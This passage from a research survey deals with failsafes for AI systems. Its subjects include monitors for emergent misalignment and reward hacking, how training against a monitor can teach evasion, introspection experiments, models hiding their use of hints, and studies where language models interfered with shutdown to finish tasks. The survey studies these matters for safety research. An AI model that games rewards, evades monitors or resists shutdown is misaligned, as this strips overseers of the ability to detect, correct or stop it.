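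They then varied the share of bad answers in a training set of 6,000. At 5 per cent, the toxic persona was noticeably more active, but tests of behaviour still found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. This is the best-known case of an internal measure changing before behaviour does. However, the team trained a separate model for each share and examined it only after training, so the experiment shows that the persona responds to a smaller amount of bad data but did not measure whether it appears at an earlier training step. A model trained with 5 per cent bad answers may also never misbehave, in which case the signal would be a false alarm.

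The change in this one feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one that the team examined. This doesn't establish how often the feature would misclassify new models, because the team had ranked the features by how much their activity rose in nine of those same misaligned models. In one encouraging case outside the main experiment, a model trained to cheat on coding problems had a more active toxic persona feature but scored zero on the main misalignment test. Broader tests showed that the model had become more deceptive, so the feature had responded to something the main test missed.

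The features do not seem peculiar to GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar ones in four openly available models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and brought the rate of such answers in misaligned models back to nearly normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned model existed. If that holds up, developers would not need to see a failure to know what to measure, and could install the sensor before training starts.

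Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are meant for this kind of use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automatic procedure can produce one from a plain-language description of a trait. The vector is the difference between average activations with and without the trait, as in the two-number example, and developers can use it to monitor and steer a model.

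Nghiem and colleagues compared a vector of this type for "evil" with their own seven-trait monitor. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion adjustable values and saved a version, or checkpoint, every ten steps. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its scored answers were misaligned. They fitted a statistical model to runs on four datasets and used it to convert the readings at each checkpoint into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The test covered 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, and 217 of those checkpoints were dangerous.

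| Monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven random directions | 43.9% | not compared here |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of directions clearly matters. The result for training loss fits the poor record of ordinary logs. The seven-trait monitor also did well in a matched comparison, in which the team fine-tuned models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In one model, training on sensible answers moved the activations 72 per cent as far as training on dangerous ones. The monitor still flagged under 1 per cent of the safe checkpoints across all the models, because it used the pattern across the seven traits as well as the distance.

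The monitor was much worse at giving early warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it tripped before the rate of misbehaviour crossed 6 per cent in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen and afterwards in four. The mean lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero, though checkpoints were ten steps apart, so a lead of a few steps could have gone unnoticed. The team had also fitted the monitor to the rate of misbehaviour at the current checkpoint, so there was little reason to expect it to trip early. Fitting it to the rate 20 or 30 steps later would better test whether the activations contain a warning. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes tracking internal measures and behaviour together throughout fine-tuning, with harmless runs for comparison, which would help answer that question.

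All of this measures how far a signal precedes visible misbehaviour. If the misbehaviour is still reversible when it appears, the lead time $L$ is longer than that. Reversal can be easy, as when Wang and colleagues at OpenAI removed nearly all the misalignment caused by insecure code with 35 small steps of training on secure code. A signal that arrives with the first bad answers could therefore still be early enough, provided the model has not been acting on anything important in the meantime.

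The seven-trait monitor is also sensitive to how developers train the model. It missed about 22 per cent of dangerous checkpoints when fine-tuning changed the whole model instead of a small added component (an adapter). On one larger model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until the team recalibrated it, and 16.4 per cent after that. It also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, because it measures change and relies on the starting point being sound. Recalibration did not fix this properly.

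Two other internal signals have proved unreliable. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that emergent misalignment comes with a sudden rotation in the adapter's values and a spike in the gradient norm, the size of the correction computed at each training step. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for both while training a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The rotation appeared around step 200 of the first phase and did not recur in the later ones. The only gradient spike came at about the same step, and they considered it spurious. Neither signal reliably coincided with or preceded a change in behaviour.

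The same experiments cast some doubt on how easily the harm can be reversed. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model and protect it against further risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid cure disappeared when Rao's team made the lengths similar. This suggests checking whether a "cured" model has simply learned to write longer answers, though it doesn't refute OpenAI's result, because the team used one model and mostly one subject.

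Progress on the intended task may be an easier warning sign to monitor. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned in both runs. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had already learned, on average, 93 per cent of the task of writing insecure code by the last safe checkpoint.

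This suggests stopping once the task score levels off, although the margin varies widely. The last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40, and for one model it was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. Stopping at 90 per cent of the final task score would have worked in five of the seven runs. In the other two, the models had reached only 75 and 87 per cent of that score by their last safe checkpoint, so training would probably have stopped too late. When the training data was bad medical advice, which resembles the eventual misbehaviour more closely than code does, early stopping avoided the problem in 67 per cent of cases.

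Arnold and Lörch (2025) tracked the sequence of changes in aspects of a model's answers, such as style, using order parameters, which in physics are quantities that show which phase a system is in. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, they found that alignment made up only about 3 per cent of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. An odd shift in tone might therefore be an early sign of misalignment. But this result gives only the order of events, with no measured lead time or error rate, and developers often change a model's tone on purpose when fine-tuning it.

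### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. It is the form of over-optimisation that language model developers see most often. A monitor that detected it from activations would not need $\theta$, the bound on how wrong the proxy can be.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built such a monitor for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They trained linear probes on the activations to distinguish the two versions, then averaged the probes' output over all the tokens in an answer and the last four layers. They counted an average of 0.5 or more as hacking.

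The researchers tested the monitor on model versions it had not seen, fine-tuned on mixtures containing 5 to 90 per cent hacking examples. They used GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers as the ground truth. The monitor's F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The paper doesn't give separate rates for missed cases and false alarms in these results, and both are needed to judge a failsafe.

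The probes produce a reading at every token, so they could in principle be used to stop an answer before it is finished. When the models reasoned step by step, the signal in Llama was strongest near the start and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. Wilhelm and colleagues regard the internal signal as an earlier warning than a judgement of the finished answer, which it must be, because the probes take readings while the answer is being written. They did not measure how far the signal preceded the first visible sign of hacking.

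A high reading on the first few tokens may show only that the model has been trained on hacks, not that this particular answer will contain one. The probes were trained to identify which version of the model was running, and every token from the hacking version had the same label, whether or not a hack was under way. Such a reading would still be useful for inspecting a model before release, but to help stop a hack in progress, the probes would need training examples that mark when the hack occurs.

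A forecast can also come from behaviour alone. *SimHack* (2026) draws on 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems, with 33 different training recipes. It predicts a range of times at which detectable hacking might begin without carrying out the training run, so the developer can change the plan before training starts, which a reading taken during training does not allow. The rate at which a model hacks before training was not enough to make this prediction, because the start of hacking also depends on the recipe and on chance. Changes to the training chosen using the forecasts delayed the start of hacking by 96.6 per cent.

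### Oscillation in agents that revise themselves

A system can also go wrong by correcting itself too strongly. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied this at Massachusetts General Hospital using Pythia, a program in which several AI agents repeatedly rewrite a language model's instructions while the model's weights stay fixed. The model had to decide whether a clinical note recorded a given symptom. Shortness of breath appeared in 23 per cent of the notes, chest pain in 12 per cent and brain fog after Covid in 3 per cent.

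Some agents explain why the model missed cases, and others explain its false positives. Pythia has a target for each kind of error and works on whichever it has not met, starting with missed cases if it has met neither. It then rewrites the instructions, up to seven times in this study. It used 200 notes for these revisions, and the team checked each version on another 200.

For brain fog, sensitivity (the share of true cases that the model found) on the second set swung between 1.0 and 0.0. It fell to zero at the third and sixth versions, while accuracy stayed between 95 and 97 per cent. Accuracy stayed high because 97 per cent of the notes don't mention brain fog, so a program that always answers "no" is right 97 per cent of the time. Sensitivity swung because stricter instructions removed false positives but also lost true cases, and the attempt to recover those cases made the instructions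 too loose.

Three per cent of 200 notes is about six cases, so a single note changes the sensitivity by 17 percentage points. Chance is still a poor explanation for swings this large, because a version that could find half of all such cases would miss all six only about once in 64 tries. The claim that performance falls more for rarer symptoms has weaker support. Between the first and last versions, the F1 score fell by 64 per cent for brain fog, but it fell more for shortness of breath (45 per cent), the most common of the three symptoms, than for chest pain (17 per cent).

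The team tried two remedies. A guiding agent watched the results and ordered a change of direction whenever they failed to improve. For brain fog, this raised the F1 score to 0.47 on the notes used for the revisions but lowered it to zero on the others, so the instructions had become fitted to the first set. A selector agent instead let all seven revisions finish, then chose the version with the best score on the first set. This avoided the collapse, with F1 scores of 0.25 for brain fog, 0.72 for chest pain and 0.75 for shortness of breath.

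In all three cases the selector chose the first version, so the successful remedy discarded everything the self-improvement had done afterwards. For brain fog this was too cautious, since the second version would have scored 0.44, but nobody could have known that from the notes used for selection. Pythia already had a simpler safeguard, which returned to the previous instructions whenever the score fell and then tried to improve them again, but it did not prevent the swings. Keeping every version and comparing them all at the end worked better than stepping back one version at a time.

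Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a web summary by the same group, recommends letting a chaotic process run and then picking the best result. This is reasonable for sorting old notes, where a bad version harms nobody, but it would be poor advice for a system whose bad versions act on patients or spend money before the best one is picked. The summary also describes the guiding agent as making the oscillations worse, whereas the paper reports smaller oscillations on the notes used for revision and worse results on new ones. One guiding agent that failed on about six cases is weak evidence against intervening in general.

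Oscillation is still a candidate symptom. If a process overcorrects each time, its readings alternate around the target and successive readings are negatively correlated, as in training at the edge of stability. If each overshoot is larger than the one before, a monitor could in principle detect the growing swings before the worst one. Seven versions are far too few to test this idea, and in the hospital study the first collapse came at the third version. The team did not measure a lead time.

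*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* addresses a related problem, in which small changes in the wording of instructions can flip a model's answers. It found that more accurate instructions are not necessarily more stable, but that optimising for stability as well as accuracy reduced the flips.

### When training rewards the absence of the signal

Developers who have a good sensor for misbehaviour will be tempted to train against it, by lowering the reward whenever the sensor trips. The sensor's reading then becomes part of the proxy objective and is subject to Goodhart's law. Training can avoid the penalty either by removing the misbehaviour or by changing the model so that it still misbehaves but no longer trips the sensor. The reward is the same in both cases, so it does not favour removing the misbehaviour.

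In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked once training penalised what it flagged. All the error rates above come from models that had no incentive to avoid being flagged, so we should not expect the same rates for a model trained against the same monitor.

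A failsafe can avoid most of this if its readings only trigger a halt or a return to an earlier version and never enter the reward. Even then, repeated restarts select somewhat for bad runs that the monitor misses. Suppose 90 of every 100 training runs go wrong, the monitor catches 98 per cent of those, and the developers keep restarting until a run passes. About 1.8 bad runs pass for every 10 good ones, so about 15 per cent of the runs that pass are bad. After several restarts, developers should change whatever is causing the failures, and check the run that finally passes with a test that was not used to choose it.

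### Candidate symptoms

For comparison, the table also includes two signals from outside this group, falling entropy and slow recovery from disturbances. Models' reports about themselves are a separate kind of evidence.

| Symptom | What it tracks | Evidence | Measured lead | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona feature | Activity linked to villainous characters | Wang and colleagues at OpenAI: separated all the models examined | None in time; rose at 5% bad data, before misbehaviour at 25% or 75% | Can rise in models that show no misbehaviour |
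| "Evil" persona vector | Movement towards a described trait | Nghiem and colleagues: 3.7% missed, 25.5% false alarms | No figure from this test | Flags many safe checkpoints |
| Drift in seven traits | Change in alignment-related activations | Nghiem and colleagues: 1.8% missed, 2.0% false alarms | Mean 0.4 steps, median 0 | Fails if the model was misaligned at the start |
| Adapter rotation and gradient spikes | Sudden changes in training updates | Rao and colleagues: no consistent link with behaviour | None reliable | Can appear or vanish without a change in behaviour |
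| Task score levelling off | Completion of the intended learning | Schreiber and Goldstein: 93% learned before misalignment, on average | None in steps; 90% learned first in 5 of 7 runs | Also happens in healthy runs |
| Reward-hacking probe | Resemblance to a model trained on hacks | Wilhelm and colleagues: F1 of 0.76 to 0.95 on mixed data | None | May reflect past training, not a coming hack |
| Oscillation | Repeated overcorrection | Cagan and colleagues: one program, three symptoms | None | A few cases can produce large swings |
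| Falling entropy | Loss of variety in outputs | Forecasts of reasoning performance | About 200 steps, for a stall | Also falls while a model improves |
| Slow recovery | Gradual loss of stability | Laboratory yeast and simulations | None for AI failures | Absent before a sudden shock |

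## Can a system diagnose its own failure?

So far, people have read the warning signs from outside, by measuring a model's activations, scoring its answers or checking its training records. For a failsafe to work without people, the system must detect its own failure. This is possible if the part that detects failure keeps working when the rest has failed. Relying on an AI's own reasoning is much riskier, although language models sometimes detect when researchers tamper with their internal state.

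### Proposed designs

Babcock and colleagues divide tripwires into semantic and technical ones. A semantic tripwire checks the content of the system's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire checks only how the program runs, for example whether it has modified itself. Babcock and colleagues also suggest fake escape routes to detect a system that tries to leave its container.

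They compare a semantic tripwire to an assert statement, a line of code that stops a program if an assumption turns out to be false. Unlike an ordinary assert, the tripwire should be hidden from the program that contains it. In 2017 they thought it was too early to design the content of semantic tripwires, because most of the algorithms that advanced AI would use did not yet exist. They recommended starting with technical tripwires.

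The activation probes in the previous section are early semantic tripwires, and they make mistakes. A technical tripwire can check a fact almost without error. For instance, a small program can detect self-modification by computing a short fingerprint of the file that holds the model's weights and comparing it with a saved one. But a changed fingerprint doesn't show whether the change was harmful.

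Latta (2025), in *Could Self-Awareness Naturally Regulate Superintelligence?*, would leave the judgement to the AI. His Recursive Brake Hypothesis is that an AI with a lasting model of itself may start to restrain its own upgrades. He describes four brakes:

- **Continuity:** the AI changes itself in small steps and audits each one, so that it keeps its identity and goals.
- **Epistemic:** it simulates an upgrade first and goes ahead only if it is confident enough that it will still work. Latta's example is more than 99.999 per cent.
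- **Ethical:** it rejects upgrades that would harm others or conflict with its values.
- **Existential:** it limits its growth so that its understanding keeps pace with its abilities.

Latta offers this as a concept and reports no test of it. The confidence requirement would be hard to meet by testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an upgrade fails less than once in 100,000 uses, the AI would need about 300,000 consecutive trials without a failure. Even if every estimate were right, a series of 1,000 upgrades, each with a risk of 1 in 100,000, would have a 1 per cent chance of including a failure. The larger problem is that the AI calculates its own confidence, so a fault that makes it overconfident also lets it go ahead with upgrades it should reject.

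The post on *The Structural Singularity of Self-Optimizing AI* lists bounded recursion, architectural constraints and modular meta-evaluation as remedies, without details. Bounded recursion is easy to build. The programming language Python, for example, normally uses a simple counter to stop a program once its function calls are nested about 1,000 deep. Modular meta-evaluation presumably means that a separate component judges the system. How much that helps depends on how separate the component is.

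### The regress argument

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no monitor of this kind can work if it reasons. The argument has five steps:

1. Every physical system has limited bandwidth, energy and computing capacity, so its ordinary mechanisms will sometimes fail under load.
2. It therefore needs a monitor that suspends processing before a failure does harm.
3. A monitor that works by inference, concluding for instance that "my processing is compromised, so I should halt", uses the same capacity that it is checking. If that capacity is damaged, so is the diagnosis.
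4. Checking the monitor takes a second monitor, which needs a third, and so on without end.
5. The alarm must therefore interrupt the system directly, without inference. Sarma's examples are the pain that pulls a hand off a hot stove and the watchdog timer, a device that restarts a computer when its software hangs.

The third step is true of a monitor that shares every fault with the system. Someone who has memorised the wrong exchange rate can check an invoice twice and get the same wrong total. But a colleague who looks up the rate will find the mistake because, although she is also reasoning, her faults are different.

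We can put numbers on this. Let $c$ be the share of failures that also disable the monitor, and $m$ the share of the remaining failures that it misses. The share of all failures that go unnoticed is

$$u = c + (1-c)\,m.$$

Suppose $m$ is 5 per cent. If the system and monitor share no faults, 5 per cent of failures go unnoticed. If a fifth of failures also disable the monitor, $u$ rises to 24 per cent, and if all of them do, it rises to 100 per cent. When a fifth of failures disable the monitor, adding a second one with the same weaknesses only reduces $u$ from 24 to 20.2 per cent. If the two monitors share no faults with the system or each other, the second reduces $u$ from 5 to 0.25 per cent.

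The endless chain in the fourth step is therefore less of a problem than it seems. Three fully independent monitors would miss about one failure in 8,000. The chain never reaches certainty, but engineers don't need it to. A device that doesn't reason faces the same regress because it can also break, as the relief valve at Three Mile Island did when it stuck open.

Sarma contrasts a human pilot with an autopilot that carries on smoothly through a storm although its instruments contradict each other. Real autopilots can detect such contradictions. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected itself because their readings disagreed. This simple comparison of readings worked, but the pilots then failed to recognise that the aircraft was stalling, and it crashed.

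Sarma concludes more broadly that a language model trained on human feedback cannot contain the necessary alarm, because everything it does results from maximising a score. At most, this applies to the model alone, because developers can attach an alarm that no score controls. Sarma regards a hardware watchdog as external to the software and wants the alarm to be integrated into the agent. That distinction matters for Sarma's main question of what makes something an agent, but a failsafe only has to be part of the running system as a whole.

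### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a counter that runs separately from the main software and counts down from a set value, say two seconds. As long as the software is working, it resets the counter every half second or so. If the software freezes, the resets stop, the counter reaches zero and the watchdog restarts the machine.

The watchdog therefore triggers when an expected signal doesn't arrive. It needs neither a diagnosis of the fault nor a report from the failing software. HSE's rule that a protective device should move to its tripped position when it loses power follows the same principle.

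Because a watchdog is so simple, it detects only simple failures. Software that does the wrong thing on schedule keeps resetting the counter. A language model stuck repeating a phrase still produces tokens at the normal rate, so a watchdog would not detect the problem. Some watchdogs also trip when a reset comes too early, which catches a program that runs too fast but not one that makes mistakes at normal speed.

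Developers could make the expected signal harder to produce. For example, the system might have to answer 20 questions every hour, drawn from a large private collection, with a separate program halting it if it gets fewer than 16 right. A healthy system that answers 95 per cent of such questions correctly would pass 99.7 per cent of the time, while a degraded one that answers 60 per cent correctly would pass about 5 per cent of the time. The healthy system would still cause a false alarm about every 16 days. The quiz would also detect only a loss of the abilities it tests, so a system that had kept its abilities but changed its goals could pass every time.

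### What Rice's theorem rules out

No program can correctly determine, for every AI, whether it will ever misbehave. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If some programs have a particular property of behaviour and others lack it, no test can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

No test can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "launch". For any program P that prints nothing, we can write a new program that runs P and then prints "launch". The new program prints the word only if P finishes, so a test that could predict the printing would also reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general test can do that.

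The theorem only excludes tests that are right about every program, so a failsafe can still use a cautious test that is sometimes wrong. For example, a test that rejects every program containing a print command would never approve one that prints "launch", but it would reject many harmless programs. A failsafe can likewise trip whenever it cannot establish that continuing is safe, though this will cause false alarms.

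We can also limit the question to a fixed number of steps. To find out whether a program prints "launch" within its first million steps, we can simply run it for a million steps. A failsafe that runs alongside the system can intercept the print command when the program tries to use it, so it doesn't have to predict anything, but it must act before the word is printed.

The theorem applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle they could all be checked. In practice there are too many, since even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

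### Programs that simulate themselves

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar limit for self-improvement: no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program improves it. A system can still use a cautious test, like the validation margin that Wang, Dorchen and Jin proposed, but the test will reject some good changes.

The paper's main idea is an "introspection threshold", a level of ability rather than a point at which a failsafe triggers. The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in the 1940s that machines below a certain complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. A machine that copies itself needs a description of itself, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that an AI needs something similar to keep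 improving without human help.

Their construction uses a theorem by Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain and use its own source code. The program simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies its code accordingly, and the new version then does the same. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that only a system built this way can sustain its own improvement. They prove part of this in a formal model, where a self-contained program that can deliberately change any part of itself must contain a full description of itself, but they don't prove that the changes improve the program.

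Self-simulation could help a system test an upgrade before adopting it, as in Latta's proposal, but it is less useful for diagnosing a failure that has already begun. The simulated copy inherits the program's faults, and if the faulty part is the one that evaluates the results, it may approve a broken version, as in Sarma's third step. An exact simulation also takes at least as long as the run it imitates, so on the same hardware it can't show how the failure will develop before it does.

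Current language models are far from meeting the formal requirement. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's weights are far larger than the text it can take in at once, and that there is no established evidence that deployed models can read or control their own weights. They say models have "quasi-introspection", meaning fragments of self-knowledge that are useful in places but incomplete and unreliable. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that language models could not correct their own reasoning errors without outside feedback and often did worse after revising their answers.

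### Can language models notice tampering?

A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of its internal state, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing about inner life and can imitate that writing. Researchers need to know the internal state independently so they can compare it with what the model says. Anthropic's researchers did this by creating the state themselves. Anthropic announced the experiments in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), and Lindsey (2026) describes them in detail in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

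Lindsey found the direction for a concept such as bread by comparing activations, much as Nghiem and colleagues did for traits. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the direction to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything. He counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the concept and reported the injection before using the word. If the model had used the word first, it could have worked out the answer by reading its own text.

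At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections also didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose right answer was "no", so it wasn't simply becoming more agreeable.

Weak injections usually went unnoticed. Strong ones dominated the model's answers and made them confused or garbled. An injection of "dust", for instance, made the model describe a speck of dust as if it were there. The strongest disturbances had damaged the model's ability to report them, as the regress argument predicts.

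Detection also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection. It answered "yes" 42 per cent of the time with an injection, but also 20 per cent without one, so a failsafe couldn't rely on such a vague question.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intentional. This suggests that the model uses its earlier internal state to judge whether it meant to say something. It also means that anyone who can alter that state can make the model claim it intended an output it didn't choose.

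### Replications and missed injections

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. The models often detected an injection without identifying the concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time. Detection alone could be enough for a failsafe, which doesn't need to identify a fault to halt.

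Their control questions gave less encouraging results. At one of the settings where detection looked most genuine, Qwen claimed in 29 per cent of its coherent answers after an injection that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often to the real question than to any control question, so some of the detection seems real, but part of it is a tendency to say "yes" when disturbed. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) used plainer control questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this earlier work also traced part of the effect to a general shift towards "yes", although harder tests with ten sentences still showed some real detection.

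Zou and colleagues designed a test that a model can't pass just by being biased towards "yes". They injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, or nowhere, and the model had to name the place or answer "none". Guessing among the ten places would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Study | Model and conditions | Injections detected | False reports without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1, concept named correctly | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
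| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, best layer | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| Zou and colleagues | Three smaller models, place named correctly | 44–66% | 11–37% |

The true rate of false reports could still be as high as 3 per cent where a study found none in 100 trials, and as high as about 10 per cent where it found none in 30. If a failsafe questioned a model every ten minutes, a rate of 1 per cent would cause more than one false alarm a day on average. Zou and colleagues also tested under favourable conditions, using the layer, the strength and the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Even so, when they shuffled the digits that labelled the places, one model reported an injection in 87 per cent of the trials that had none.

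Repeatedly asking a model whether a concept has been injected wouldn't catch every miss. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) split 500 concepts into two groups, which a model detected on average 66 and 9 per cent of the time. If repeated answers were independent, asking five times would reveal over 99 per cent of injections in the first group but only about 37 per cent in the second.

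In some misses, the model has the information but doesn't report it. Lederman and Mahowald found that even when a model answered "no", its middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, but later layers suppressed the signal. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

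Macar and colleagues traced part of the suppression to training that teaches models to refuse requests. When they removed the refusal direction from the model's activations, detection of injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false positives rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. A small trained addition to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points without increasing false positives. Before it was trained to act as an assistant, the same model reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another family of models, the ability to distinguish the two cases first appeared during training that compared preferred answers with rejected ones.

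This is a reason for a failsafe to read the middle layers directly instead of relying on the model's report. The reporting mechanism is also easy to disable. Zou and colleagues found that 32 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, largely controlled whether a model reported an injection. These were 3 to 4 per cent of all the heads. Resetting their outputs could suppress the report even when other heads still carried the location of the injection.

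### Detecting the wrong thing

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that these models detect tampering specifically. They suggest the models may be detecting anomalies in general, without monitoring their own states. In Lindsey's test, an injection is the only unusual event, so a model that notices anything odd will do well. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which an odd prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the prompts from injections.

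They illustrate the difference with a simple rule that reports tampering whenever the activations become unusually large. The rule might be reliable, but they wouldn't count it as introspection, because nothing in it represents the system's own state as such. A failsafe doesn't need to be introspective in this sense, however, and the rule is close to the direct, unreasoning alarm that Sarma calls for.

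A system that diagnoses its own failures has to tell an internal fault from a strange input. Users often send models odd text, and a failsafe that tripped on all of it would be useless. A system can also make the opposite mistake and attribute an internal fault to its input. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that models that can process images often reported an injected concept as something visible in the picture.

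An injection is also a poor imitation of many real failures because it changes activations suddenly and doesn't fit the surrounding text. Harmful training changes the weights gradually, and the altered activations become normal for that model. The seven-trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues could detect such a change because it had readings from before the training. A model has no such readings unless developers provide them, so a model that can detect injections may still miss gradual drift.

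### Reporting misconduct

Models can nevertheless describe some of what training has done to them. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaugrante and colleagues (2026) in which misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, and the ratings closely followed how harmfully they behaved. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest using such reports as an additional safety check, but warn that a deceptive model could lie. The ratings also describe general tendencies, while a failsafe would need to detect a particular act as it was happening.

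Reports about particular acts are less reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answers in models' prompts. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. The survey also describes conflicting evidence on whether a model has any special access to itself. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical.

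Training can improve self-reports, as the small addition by Macar and colleagues did for reports of injections. Training a model to report misconduct is harder, because developers need examples in which they know what the model did. Those examples come from misconduct that somebody has already caught or deliberately provoked, so the model may not learn to report kinds that nobody has noticed. If admitting to a shortcut lowers the task score, training discourages the admission, so developers should reward honest reports separately and leave the task score unchanged.

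Even an accurate self-report doesn't stop a system by itself. Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injected concepts, and the models learned to report them but still didn't resist their influence. A self-report can therefore serve as a sensor only if something other than the model carries out the halt.

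## Would a capable system let the failsafe act?

Once a failsafe has detected a failure, something has to halt the system, and a capable system might be able to prevent that. Most goals give a system some reason to do so. Researchers have proposed removing that reason by making the system uncertain about what people want, or by making shutdown its goal. Both ideas work in simple models, but nobody has shown that either would work in a highly capable AI.

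### Why most goals favour staying on

A robot may disable its own off switch even if nobody gave it a wish to survive because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, which is worth 10 points, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 9. If it first disables the switch, losing 0.2 points for the delay, its expected score is 9.8. A robot that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch.

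More generally, let $V$ be the value of the task, $q$ the chance of an interruption and $k$ the number of points the robot loses by disabling the switch. The robot gains by disabling it whenever $qV > k$. A 3-point penalty for tampering would raise $k$ to 3.2 and deter the coffee robot, but not a robot whose task is worth 100 points.

The calculation assumes that an interruption lowers the robot's score, which isn't always true. Suppose the switch is a failsafe that trips only when the robot is about to break down and spill the coffee anyway. Leaving it on gives an expected score of 9, and disabling it gives 8.8. A system may therefore have no reason to resist a reliable failsafe against its own collapse. Over-optimisation is different, because halting at the peak of the true value stops the system from gaining more proxy reward.

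Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for expecting systems to resist shutdown needs more assumptions than its supporters usually state. Staying on may help a system achieve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. To predict what a system will do, we would need to know all its goals and how it weighs them. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so a system that expects one has a reason to accept shutdown.

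*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that several of thirteen language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often this happened. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes this behaviour in one model to confusion about which instruction took priority. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports no confirmed case outside controlled research. The experiments are therefore better evidence that an unfinished task can lead a model to interfere with shutdown than that models have a general drive to survive.

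### The off-switch game

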